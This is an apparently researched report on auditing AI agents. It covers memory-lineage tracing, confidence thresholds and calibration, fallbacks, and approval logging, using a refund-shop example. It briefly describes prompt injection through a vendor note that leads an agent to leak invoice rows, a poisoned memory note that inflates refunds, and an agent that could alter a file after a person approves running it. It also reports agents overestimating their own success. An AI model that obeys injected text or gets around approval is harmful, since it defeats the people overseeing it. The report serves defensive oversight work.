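| Equal weights | Every entry in the prompt gets a weight of 1 | Counts entries the model ignored |
| A second model's judgment | Another model scores how much each entry contributed | May mistake similar wording for influence, or miss influence after rewording |
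| Attention weights | Software adds up how strongly the model's internal attention mechanism connected the new text to the entry | A strong connection need not have changed the result |
| Rerunning without the entry | The agent repeats the task with the entry removed | Results vary by chance, and another entry may have the same effect |

Equal weights err on the side of caution by including every recorded candidate, and therefore everything that was in the prompt. If an agent retrieves ten entries for each new one it writes, a single untrusted entry can soon make much of the memory untrusted. The method also can't detect a source that the software failed to list.

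A second model, the judge, can narrow this down, but it has to read the suspicious text to score it, and the text may sway its judgment. Ouyang and Hou pass each entry to the judge as quoted data and tell it not to follow any instructions in the entry, but they accept that some risk remains. They also show the judge at most 20 candidates and only about the first 2,000 characters of each, so it would miss the sentence about the $500 if that came at the end of a long email.

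Reading attention weights requires access to the model's internals, which the providers of most commercial models don't give. Ouyang and Hou call this method the strongest of their three but report no measurements of it. A large weight on the $500 note would show that the model processed the note, but not that the note raised the refund, because a model might attend closely to the note and then disregard it.

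Rerunning comes closest to the definition of influence, but one rerun is not enough. Suppose the agent recommends $340 in 60% of runs whether or not it has the note. If the auditor runs it once with the note and once without, the chance that only one of the two runs produces $340 is

2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48

In almost half of such comparisons, the note would appear to matter although it has no effect.

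Suppose the auditor runs the agent 20 times with the note and 20 times without it, and the agent recommends $340 in 18 runs with the note and 17 without. That would be little evidence that the note influenced the recommendation. If only 6 of the runs without the note had produced the $340 recommendation, the auditor would have good evidence that the note makes it more likely.

Removing one entry at a time can also miss influence. If the March summary was also in the prompt and had the same effect as the note, taking out either one alone might change nothing. The auditor would have to remove both. Ten entries make 45 pairs, so testing each pair 20 times would take 900 runs.

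Reruns must use saved tool results or a simulated payment service, because a test should not issue real refunds. If the agent makes a tool call in the rerun that it didn't make originally, there is no saved result.

It makes sense to use equal weights for routine protection, where a false alarm does little harm, and to save reruns for disputed decisions. Some systems test memory entries in advance. Ding and colleagues describe one that measures how each candidate entry changes the agent's output before deciding which ones to put in the prompt. This filters out entries that look relevant but mislead.

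### Snapshots, overwritten entries and deletion

A rerun needs the memory as it was at the time of the decision. One way to preserve it is a snapshot, a copy of the whole memory at a particular moment, but periodic snapshots can miss notes that change between them. Suppose the shop takes a snapshot every midnight. If the software writes a note at 9:00, the agent retrieves it at 10:02, and the software overwrites it at 15:00, no snapshot will contain the version the agent retrieved.

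A log of every change avoids this gap, because a program can replay the changes up to 10:02. Ding and colleagues point out that an embedding index is easy to edit but can't return to an earlier state. An append-only log can, they note, but discarding old records to save space breaks the chains of sources. Repeating the original search on today's memory may give different results, because the entries and their ranking may have changed. The retrieval log should therefore record the identifiers and versions of the retrieved entries, and their exact text should remain available.

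Overwriting causes trouble even when the new information is correct. If the shop corrects the $500 note, any summary the software already made from it keeps the old claim. Ding and colleagues found that systems rarely re-examine derived entries after a correction. They also cite a study in which standard retrieval returned outdated facts 15% to 40% of the time when the underlying information kept changing. Each entry should therefore have a date after which the software must recheck it.

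Deletion has the same weakness. Some systems "forget" by ranking old entries lower, so the right request can still retrieve them. Others delete the entry a user can see but keep its embedding, summaries and saved prompts. A program can follow lineage links to find the derived entries and delete or recheck them. MemLineage adds a marker recording which entry was deleted and why, and keeps the record that the entry existed. Keeping such records can conflict with a duty to erase personal data.

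When the shop discovers the origin of the $500 note, it is better to mark the note as invalid than to delete it, so that the agent can't use it again but an auditor can still read it. The retrieval log lists every task since June in which the note reached the agent. If there are 30, staff can start with those in which the agent paid money without a supervisor. Some refunds may have been too high, and correcting those is harder than correcting the memory. The collection by Ding and colleagues includes 27 works on rollback, but that total covers restoring an earlier memory, undoing a half-finished task and reversing an outside effect such as a payment, so work on reversing outside effects is even rarer than the total suggests. Several memory systems can return to an earlier saved state, but they don't link that state to the decisions it affected.

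### Shared memory and knowledge in model weights

Companies often let several agents use one memory. A sales agent might store the customer's claim about the $500, and a refund agent might retrieve it weeks later. The log then needs to show which agent wrote the entry, which agent read it, and which version it read, since another agent could change the entry in between. Wang and colleagues also want the log to show which agent first introduced a claim, which agents checked it, and which only repeated it. Otherwise, three agents that copied the same email could look like three independent confirmations.

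Shared memory also needs limits on who may use an entry and for what. A promise to one customer should not become a rule for all customers because a program merged their profiles. Ding and colleagues warn that merging and automatic linking can cause this kind of wider use, and that the usual retrieval tests don't detect it because they score only whether the right content comes back. MemLineage keeps its log on a single machine, and Ouyang and Hou did not test it with copies of a memory on several machines.

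Lineage tracing cannot track what a system has learned if that information is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model processes text. If the shop trained its refund model on old customer conversations, the model might learn that certain customers usually receive $500. There would be no entry to retrieve, no parent to list and nothing to remove before a rerun. MemLineage would not detect this influence because it assumes the weights are trustworthy.

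Some systems now adjust their weights while in use, usually by storing the changes in small add-on modules. A company can limit the damage from a bad change by removing the whole module. But a module combines the effects of many conversations, and Ding and colleagues found no such system that could trace a behavior to the update that caused it and reverse only that update.

An auditor can still ask for the versions of the model and its modules, the date of each update and a list of the training data. The auditor can also run the same case with and without a module to test whether the module as a whole changes the recommendation. That comparison could show that something the model learned between March and June made it more generous, but not that the customer's email was the cause.

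## Uncertainty thresholds and safe fallback

Tracing memory can show an auditor that a doubtful note reached the refund agent, but not whether the agent should have stopped and asked someone. A company can decide that in advance by setting an uncertainty threshold, a confidence level below which the system may not act alone. The auditor then has to judge whether the threshold made sense and whether the confidence scores could be trusted. The auditor also needs to check what the system did when it could not proceed.

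### Chow's reject option

The reject option, which lets a machine decline to answer when it is too uncertain, comes from machines that read printed characters. Misreading a smudged digit can cause more trouble than passing it to a clerk. In papers published in 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when the machine should pass it on. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the basic rule. If a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and a rejection carries a loss of λ, a number between 0 and one half, the machine should answer only if the probability that its best answer is correct is at least 1 − λ.

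*Act or Escalate?* (2026) applies the rule to agents and points out that every tool call contains an implicit decision not to ask a person. Let p be the probability that the recommended action is right, c the cost of a review and L the cost of an error. If the agent acts alone, the expected cost is (1 − p)L. If it asks a reviewer who never errs, the cost is c. Acting alone is cheaper when (1 − p)L < c, which gives

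p > 1 − c/L

Suppose a review takes $6 of staff time and a wrong refund costs the shop $120. The threshold is 1 − 6/120 = 0.95. If the probability that the refund is correct is p = 0.97, acting without a review costs $3.60 on average, which is less than the review. At p = 0.90 it costs $12, so the agent should ask for a review.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost that can vary from case to case. The cost of an error can vary too. The threshold falls to 0.70 if a mistake would cost $20 and rises to 0.997 if it would cost $2,000. A shop that used 0.95 for every refund would send too many small refunds to its staff and too few large ones.

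### Reviewers who make mistakes

If reviewers err in 2% of cases, a review costs $6 plus 0.02 × $120, or $8.40. The agent should act alone when (1 − p) × 120 < 8.40, so the threshold drops to 0.93. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives the general form, q − c/L, where q is the probability that the reviewer is right. It then adds the cost of the agent's remaining steps if it doesn't hand over. Ten steps at 12 cents each add $1.20/$120, or 0.01, which raises the threshold to 0.94.

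The 2% error rate for reviewers is an assumption, and the real rate will vary with the kind of case. Suppose a customer's photograph of the damage is so blurred that the agent and the reviewer would each be right 80% of the time. Letting the agent act alone costs $24 on average, while sending the case to the reviewer costs $6 + $24 = $30. The agent's confidence is far below the threshold, but a review would add $6 without reducing the expected error. Research on "learning to defer", which Lin and colleagues review, therefore compares the agent's expected error with the reviewer's instead of sending on whichever cases the agent is least sure about. In this case, it would be better to ask the customer for another photograph.

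### What happens when the scores are wrong

Chow assumed that the machine knows the true probabilities. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), these probabilities are usually unknown in real problems, and later work by Fumera and colleagues found that Chow's rule does poorly when the estimates are far off.

The rule requires calibration, meaning that the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If an agent is right in only 85% of the cases it scores at 0.95, acting on them costs an average of 0.15 × $120 = $18 per case, three times the $6 cost of a review, even though the agent is following its threshold exactly.

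The scores only need to be accurate enough to put each case on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a threshold of 0.8, where true probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

A company can often repair calibration by fitting a correction to past cases, for instance by treating every 0.95 as 0.85, but this doesn't help if right and wrong decisions get similar scores. If 90% of an agent's refunds are right and it gives every refund a score of 0.90, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but a threshold would hold either all refunds or none. Researchers therefore report both expected calibration error (ECE) and AUROC. ECE groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, weighting each group by its size. AUROC, also used in the tests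 of false success, measures whether right cases score higher than wrong ones.

### Where a confidence score comes from

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) it generates. If the provider reveals these probabilities, software can combine them into a score with almost no extra computation. But they measure how sure the model was of its wording, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" split the probability between them even though they are the same answer. The training that makes a model a helpful assistant can also make the probabilities less reliable.

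The agent can also state its confidence as a number, such as "90% sure". This works with any model and adds one line of output per step. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that such numbers tend to be high and round and can shift toward what the listener seems to want.

A third kind of score measures how closely the model's outputs agree across several runs. Each run takes more compute, and agreement is hard to define for actions. Differently worded database queries can return the same rows, and identical requests can have different effects if the database changes between them. The model can also make the same mistake in every run.

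Finally, a separate predictor can score the agent. *CORA* (2026) uses one for agents that operate phone apps. The predictor computes a risk score from the goal, the screen, the recent history and the proposed action, and the software rejects any action that scores above a calibrated threshold. Other predictors use the whole run. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) argues for this because the mistake may occur long before the last action, which is all that most methods evaluate.

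Sharma and Shah would combine several kinds of evidence, including the clarity of the request, the quality and age of the data, and the results of validation checks. They don't equate a model's probability with confidence in the operation, which seems right, because a model can assign a high probability to a refund amount without any information about whether the payment service is working. They leave the formula for combining the evidence to a later document.

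### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction replaces the single score with a set of possible answers and a guarantee about how often such sets contain the right one. Suppose the shop has 99 past complaints for which it knows the right decision. For each one, software computes a number that is higher the worse the right decision fits the model's output. It sorts the 99 numbers and takes the 95th smallest as a cutoff. For a new complaint, it computes the same number for every possible decision and keeps those at or below the cutoff.

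If the new complaint is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information, its number is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. The set then has at least a 95% probability of containing the right decision. This holds for any model, even one with poor scores, though poor scores lead to large sets. The agent can act when the set has one member and ask for help when it has several. KnowNo, a robot system that Lin and colleagues describe, asks for help in this way when too many plans remain plausible.

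The 95% is an average over all cases. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) warns that it may not hold for a particular case or subgroup. Suppose 90% of complaints are in English. If the sets are right for 99% of those and 60% of the rest, the overall figure is still 95.1%.

The average guarantee also does not apply separately to the cases in which the agent acts. Suppose half of 100 complaints have one-member sets and the other half have larger ones. If all five errors fall among the one-member sets, the agent is wrong in 10% of the cases it handles alone, even though the guarantee still holds. *CORA* similarly controls the share of all proposed steps that are both harmful and executed. If that share is 1% but only one step in ten is executed, as many as 10% of the executed steps could be harmful.

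Long agent runs also break the assumption of exchangeability. Each step depends on the ones before it, so step 15 of a troubled run can't be treated as a random draw from past steps. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists further causes in deployed systems: users adapt to earlier replies, retrieval sources change, tools create feedback loops, and providers update their models. It recommends online versions of the method, which adjust as results come in. These can keep the error rate near a target over time, but an auditor investigating one disputed payment learns little from a long-run rate.

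### How errors add up over a run

A threshold for single steps is a poor guide to how reliably an agent completes a whole task. If steps are independent and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes 20 steps without an error about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰) and 100 steps about 37% of the time. At 95% per step, the threshold from the refund example, it would complete a 20-step task without an error only 36% of the time. To complete 95% of such tasks without an error, it would need to be right about 99.7% of the time at each step.

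Real steps are seldom independent, so multiplying their probabilities of success can misstate the chance that all of them succeed. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with two steps that each succeed on a coin toss. If the tosses are independent, both steps succeed 25% of the time. If the steps share one toss, both succeed 50% of the time when they both need heads, and never when one needs heads and the other tails. Each step has a 50% chance of success in all three cases, so calibrating each step's probability cannot distinguish them.

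They then measured the effect in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent finds and moves objects. A step counted as right if it didn't take the agent further from its goal. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would be error-free by then, but the actual share was 62%. Over 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual share was 27%. Multiplying the rates underestimated the share of error-free runs in this test because a step was more likely to be right if the previous one was. An agent that can notice and repair a mistake would do better still.

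Another flaw in a product of step scores is that it shrinks as a run gets longer, whatever the scores are. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested for this by replacing the agents' scores with random numbers and multiplying those. The effect of run length varied by benchmark and was small on one called REAL. Before relying on a product of scores, a company should check that it predicts failure better than the number of steps does.

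### How well agents predict their own failures

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models from late 2025 attempt 100 programming tasks that require changes to several files. A second agent built on the same model then read the finished patch and estimated the probability that it was correct. This agent could explore the code but not run the tests.

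| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The low AUROC values are more troubling than the gaps between estimate and result, because a company that knew about the gaps could correct for them. A standard correction reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error to 0.01, but its estimates separate good patches from bad so poorly that most corrected estimates would be close to 35%. Hardly any patch would reach a threshold of 0.95, so people would have to review nearly all of them.

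Asking for estimates at other times didn't solve the problem. Estimates made before any work began separated successes from failures slightly better than reviews of the finished patch, though with 100 tasks the differences could be chance. Confidence usually fell during the work. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. But for all three models, confidence fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, so a threshold applied halfway would have stopped both.

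Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs helped more. It cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. With GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered all estimates about equally. With Claude and Gemini, it lowered them more for bad patches, which would help a threshold separate bad patches from good ones, but the evidence for this larger drop is weak.

Kaddour and colleagues note that Barkan and colleagues found similar overconfidence on coding tasks in 2025. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* found overconfidence in GPT-5.1 on all five benchmarks tested, with calibration errors between 0.24 and 0.66. It also found that the average success rate across five models fell slightly, from 28.6% with the simplest method of eliciting uncertainty to 27.0% with the most elaborate. The extra questions may distract an agent from its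 task.

In a later test, Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step how likely they were to succeed. In August 2026 they ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on 300 questions that require facts from more than one article. It answered 72% correctly, more than an older open model did, but its confidence was less well calibrated. Early in a run, its stated confidence exceeded its success rate by about 25 percentage points.

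Two small open models ran in ALFWorld for up to 50 steps. Over the last ten steps, stated confidence exceeded actual success by 42 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 83 points for Llama-3.1-8B. A forecast based only on the number of steps taken so far had an AUROC of about 0.76 for both models, because failing runs go on longer. The models' own forecasts had AUROCs of 0.53 for Qwen and 0.29 for Llama. Llama's result is worse than guessing, so a monitor relying on its confidence would have tended to rank failing runs above successful ones. Both models are weak, and a frontier model may not do as badly over 50 steps, but the test with Gemini was too short to tell.

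Warnings can also come late in ALFWorld. In runs where Qwen made an error, the first error came about a third of the way through, and the agent's average confidence in its action at that step was 0.86. It recovered in 60% of these runs but completed the task in only 10%, because it had used up its steps undoing the damage.

Training can improve an agent's confidence estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, for stating at each step a confidence that matched the final outcome of the task. In ALFWorld, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. In a related test on recorded runs from three environments, the most confident 10% of steps were about 4.3 times as likely as the average step to belong to successful runs. This is limited support for letting an agent act alone when its confidence is high, because a predictor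 that used only the step number and output length had a higher AUROC than the trained confidence in two of the three environments.

The trained agent could identify from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to distinguish good and bad attempts at the same task. Such a score can show a company that a type of case is hard, but may not reveal that a particular run has gone wrong. Some failures may be impossible to catch with any score. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports only a small gain from its own method on a benchmark of software repairs, where failures are mostly silent and hard to foresee.

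### Hold, hand over, undo or stop

Besides an uncertainty threshold, the system needs a safe fallback, a state or action to move to when it may not proceed. It can hold the action and leave everything as it is, hand the case to a person, undo what it has already done, or stop the whole run.

Each of these fallbacks can go wrong. A held refund leaves the customer waiting, so the hold needs a deadline and someone responsible for it. Handing the decision to a person works only if someone is available and receives enough information to decide. Undoing an action often requires a new action with its own risks. For example, the shop can't delete a payment and can only ask for the money back. Stopping can leave a task half done. If the agent has canceled the old order but not yet placed the replacement, the customer is worse off than before the agent started.

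Sharma and Shah propose a scale of responses to falling confidence: proceed, proceed with a warning, retry, use a fallback, escalate to a person, or terminate. Retrying is appropriate only for actions that are safe to repeat, which the $200 refund was not.

The right response also depends on more than the risk of failure. Lin and colleagues adopt a measure called intervention advantage:

A = E[U | intervene] − E[U | continue]

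Here U is the value of the outcome, and the two terms are its expected values with and without the intervention, given the history so far. Two runs with the same 30% risk of failure can need different treatment. An agent that opens the wrong file can close it again, but if an agent is about to email the wrong person, someone should step in before it does. Chow's rule is the special case in which the only alternative to acting is to abstain and accept a fixed loss.

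### When stopping does harm

A moving vehicle cannot fall back on doing nothing. A self-driving car whose confidence drops too low and that brakes to a halt in the fast lane, in a tunnel or on a level crossing may cause the crash that stopping was meant to prevent. A better fallback is to slow down, signal and drive to the shoulder, so the car must still be able to steer after the fault that triggered the fallback.

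A hospital infusion pump may need opposite fallbacks for two drugs. If it is giving a drug that maintains blood pressure, stopping can kill the patient, so the pump should continue at the last rate a clinician approved and call a nurse. If it is giving an opioid and the patient's breathing is slowing, it should stop. An auditor therefore learns very little from a log entry such as "entered safe state". The log should record which state the pump entered and the conditions that made that state safe.

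The threshold formula reflects this if c includes the full cost of a hold, including harm from the delay. Suppose waiting for a reviewer would cause $150 of damage and a wrong action would cause $120. Then 1 − c/L is negative, and the rule is to act at any confidence level. A negative threshold suggests that holding is the wrong fallback and the designers need to find another.

### If the check itself fails

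A policy program can crash, or a predictor can return no score. When this happens, a system that fails closed blocks the action until the check works again, while one that fails open lets the action through. The safer choice depends on the use, just as an electric lock should stay shut in a power cut if it is on a vault but open if it is on a fire exit.

For payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, failing closed is usually right, since a delay does less harm than an unchecked action. But if a hospital program that suppresses false alarms from bedside monitors crashes, every alarm should reach the nurses, including the false ones. Designers should therefore choose the fallback separately for each action, and somebody should test it by switching the check off on purpose.

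A default value for missing confidence scores can hide the choice between failing open and failing closed. In Hathidara's experiments, the software recorded a confidence of 0.5 whenever the model failed to state one in the right format. That is reasonable in research, but in a deployed system the same default would fail closed under a threshold of 0.95 and fail open under a threshold of 0.4. Missing scores can also be common. On a shopping benchmark, the untrained model produced a readable score only 8% of the time. Logging 0.5 in such cases misleads the auditor, so the log should record the score as "missing".

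### Why irreversible actions need a fixed rule

A confidence threshold gives poor protection when an action can't be undone. Suppose an error would cost $1 million and a review still costs $6. The formula sets the threshold at 0.999994. To show that an agent is that reliable, the company would need about 500,000 consecutive error-free cases, which it will never have. The agent's confidence score can't replace this evidence, because overconfident scores are common and an attacker who can place text in the agent's prompt may be able to raise the score.

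The rule for such actions should depend on facts. A company can require approval for each one or withhold the tool. Lin and colleagues call this capability gating and suggest that coarse limits based on risk level may prevent the worst harm when fine-grained scores are inaccurate.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) proposes four risk levels. "Critical" covers irreversible harm in areas such as healthcare and infrastructure, and "high" covers serious but recoverable harm, such as faulty code or mismanaged accounts. The other two cover limited harm and output that people can easily check. Reversibility is a good basis, but sorting by field of work is too crude. It would be better to classify each tool, because a hospital's agent may spend most of its time booking rooms, while a scheduling agent, two levels lower, may be able to delete years of appointments.

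Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, propose a rule that uses no confidence score. Their framework governs agents that change engineering designs, and it keeps one list of confirmed violations and another of required facts that are still unknown. It refuses any action with a violation and holds any other action that is missing a required fact. An action can go ahead only when both lists are empty and its own acceptance conditions hold. In the refund case, the result of the first payment was a required fact that was still unknown, so this rule would have held the second payment even if the agent had been 99% sure that the first had failed. The rule depends on the list of required facts being complete, and Wang and colleagues found cases in which their own prototypes left out mandatory checks.

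### What to log

An auditor can't test a threshold from the final decision alone. A record for a small refund might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Recommended action | Refund $90 for a late parcel |
| Raw score | 0.97, or "missing" |
| Method and version | Stated by the model; wording of the question, model version, number of attempts |
| Corrected score | 0.91, with the date of the correction |
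| Threshold and version | 0.95, version 4, based on costs of $6 and $120 |
| Decision | Held |
| Fallback and result | Sent to staff, who approved it after 26 minutes |
| Later outcome | Refund was due, according to the carrier's delivery record |

The outcome is known later, so it needs its own linked entry, from a source other than the agent. The record should include the costs because they justify the threshold. If wrong refunds turn out to cost $300, the shop's 0.95 threshold was too low from the start.

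The number of attempts matters because scores vary from run to run. If a bad recommendation has a 20% chance of scoring above the threshold, and the software scores it three times and keeps the highest score, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. An auditor who sees only the highest score in the log would find nothing wrong.

### Testing a threshold

A program can easily check whether the system followed its threshold. It compares every score with the threshold in force at the time and lists the actions that scored below it but went ahead without approval. This check doesn't show whether the threshold was well chosen.

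To judge whether the threshold is set correctly, the auditor needs outcomes, especially from cases just above it. Suppose the agent handled 1,000 refunds without review. It was right in 99% of the 900 that scored above 0.97 and in 85% of the 100 that scored between 0.95 and 0.97. Handling the lower group without review cost an average of $18 per refund, while a review would have cost $6. The agent's overall accuracy of 97.6% would hide this problem.

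Opposite errors can also cancel out in an average. When Lin and colleagues tested an older open model on their 300 questions, it was underconfident by 17 points at the first step and overconfident by 32 points at the sixth. The auditor should therefore check early and late steps, types of case and customer groups separately, and note the direction of each gap as well as its size.

A clean sample proves less than people tend to think. If the true error rate is e, the probability of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. To support a claim that the rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, that probability has to be at most 5% when e is 1%:

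0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 299

If the sample contains one error, it has to grow to 473 cases. A sample of 59 error-free cases is enough to support an error rate below 5%, which the shop's threshold of 0.95 implies for cases near it.

The calculation requires a random sample of real cases with verified outcomes. Wang and colleagues report no hazardous changes in 29 tests and state that this is not a probability of safety. The tests were a fixed set, so the result shows only that the software followed its specification in those cases. Even if they had been a random sample, the true rate of hazardous changes could have been almost 10%.

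The auditor should also sample the held cases. If nearly all the held recommendations were right, the threshold may be too strict, with staff spending time on cases that don't need them. The auditor has to check this against outcomes rather than the approval rate, because reviewers may approve recommendations without looking at them.

These figures apply only to one version of the model, scoring method and threshold. At 20 verified refunds a week, the shop needs 15 weeks to collect 299, and it has to start again if the provider replaces the model in that time.

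## Recording human approval and override

When an agent hands a case to a person, the log often records that person's part in only one line, such as "approved by supervisor, 10:19". This shows that someone using the supervisor's account pressed a button, but not whether the supervisor understood the request, was free to refuse it, or approved the same action that the software then carried out.

People and AI systems share decisions in two main ways. Either the AI advises and a person acts, as when a program suggests a diagnosis and a doctor decides on the treatment, or the AI acts after a person approves, as in the refund case. Approvals are easier to record because the approval and the action can pass through the same software. A person who receives advice usually acts in another system, such as a patient's chart, and may never say whether the advice affected their decision. For advice,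 the log should therefore show whether the person opened it, what they decided and, if possible, what they thought before seeing it.

### The fields of an approval record

For the refund, the record might look like this. Some details are invented.

| Field | What it holds | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Screen contents | Everything the reviewer could see, and the version of the screen | The complaint, a photograph, the $340 recommendation |
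| Omitted evidence | Material the agent had but the screen left out | The remembered note about a $500 limit |
| Times | Arrival, opening and decision | 10:02:12, 10:18:50, 10:19:40 |
| Authority | The reviewer's identity, role and limits | Supervisor, refunds up to $1,000 |
| Workload | Requests the reviewer handled that day | 41 |
| Decision and edits | The action before and after the review | $340 changed to $200 |
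| Reason | The reviewer's own words | Part of the order is usable |
| Scope | How many actions the approval covers, and for how long | One payment, today |
| Match | The approved action compared with the executed one | $200 approved, $200 sent twice |

The opening time matters because the request waited 17 minutes but the supervisor spent only 50 seconds on it. Without the opening time, someone reading the log could mistake the wait for a long deliberation. A very short review can show that nobody read a ten-page file, but a long review is weak evidence that someone did, since the supervisor may have left the file open while doing something else.

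Some of these fields overlap with those in *Human review*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. Under this guidance, organizations should log each override with the reasons and considerations behind it, and give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough independence to challenge the system. Overrides can also be wrong, and a recorded reason lets an auditor compare it with what happened later.

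One click can also authorize many actions. *Running Codex safely* describes how OpenAI uses its own programming agent. Users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. Software can misjudge how far an approval extends. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides, in place of the user, whether Anthropic's programming agent may run a command. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated an earlier statement or approval from the user as consent.

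Comparing the approved text with the executed text isn't always enough. A reviewer who approves the command "python3 setup.py" authorizes whatever setup.py contains, and the agent could change the file between the approval and the run. The record therefore needs both the command and a hash of the file.

### What the reviewer sees

An approval request may not include the information that makes the action wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent follows instructions hidden in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks for permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

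They tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
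| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The further gain from organizing those facts is uncertain. The adjusted estimate is 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Reviewers with the best screen were also faster than those with the plain log, so time taken is a poor measure of care.

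The program that writes a statement of the combined effect can also miss violations. In a separate test, the monitor that Hossain and colleagues built for this purpose detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A reviewer who relied on the summary might never learn about the rest. The record should therefore link each statement on the screen to the log entries it is based on.

Screens in actual use tend to resemble those at the top of the table. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Some reports had both problems.

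### Approval as a habit

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Users may find a plan easier to judge than a command, although they may also reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in a purpose-built coding environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including all but six of those the testers refused. Adding the testers' review to the classifier would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

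The study supports a feature that Anthropic was promoting. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than developers at work. Part of the decline over a session could have occurred because people who clicked faster were more likely to reach 50 prompts. Even so, 13.6% is so low that a company shouldn't assume its own reviewers do well without testing them.

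Many actions never reach a person for approval. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Since August 2026, approval by a classifier has been the default for new sessions on several of its plans. An entry marked "approved" therefore has to record whether a person, a classifier or a standing rule approved the action.

Reducing the number of prompts doesn't necessarily make people more careful with the ones that remain. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who judged every action separately approved 40.3% of these seven. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence,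 such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about under those rules.

The second group saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, so fatigue alone can't explain the result. People may have felt that the system was already protecting them because they had written the rules, but Yan compared whole designs and can't isolate the cause. An auditor who found a user's "ask" rule in the log could easily mistake it for a safeguard.

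### When the AI only advises

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of its size. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced ones, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were staged, so these figures don't predict error rates in a hospital.

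Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial in which doctors could consult ChatGPT about fictitious patients. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that the 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice for one group, which scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group with error-free advice. Explanations don't reliably help either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites evidence that they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

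These results mean that an auditor can't treat a doctor's agreement with an AI system as independent confirmation. If the doctor records a rating before seeing the AI's suggestion, the auditor can see whether the suggestion changed it. This takes extra time, so a hospital might require it only for a sample of cases.

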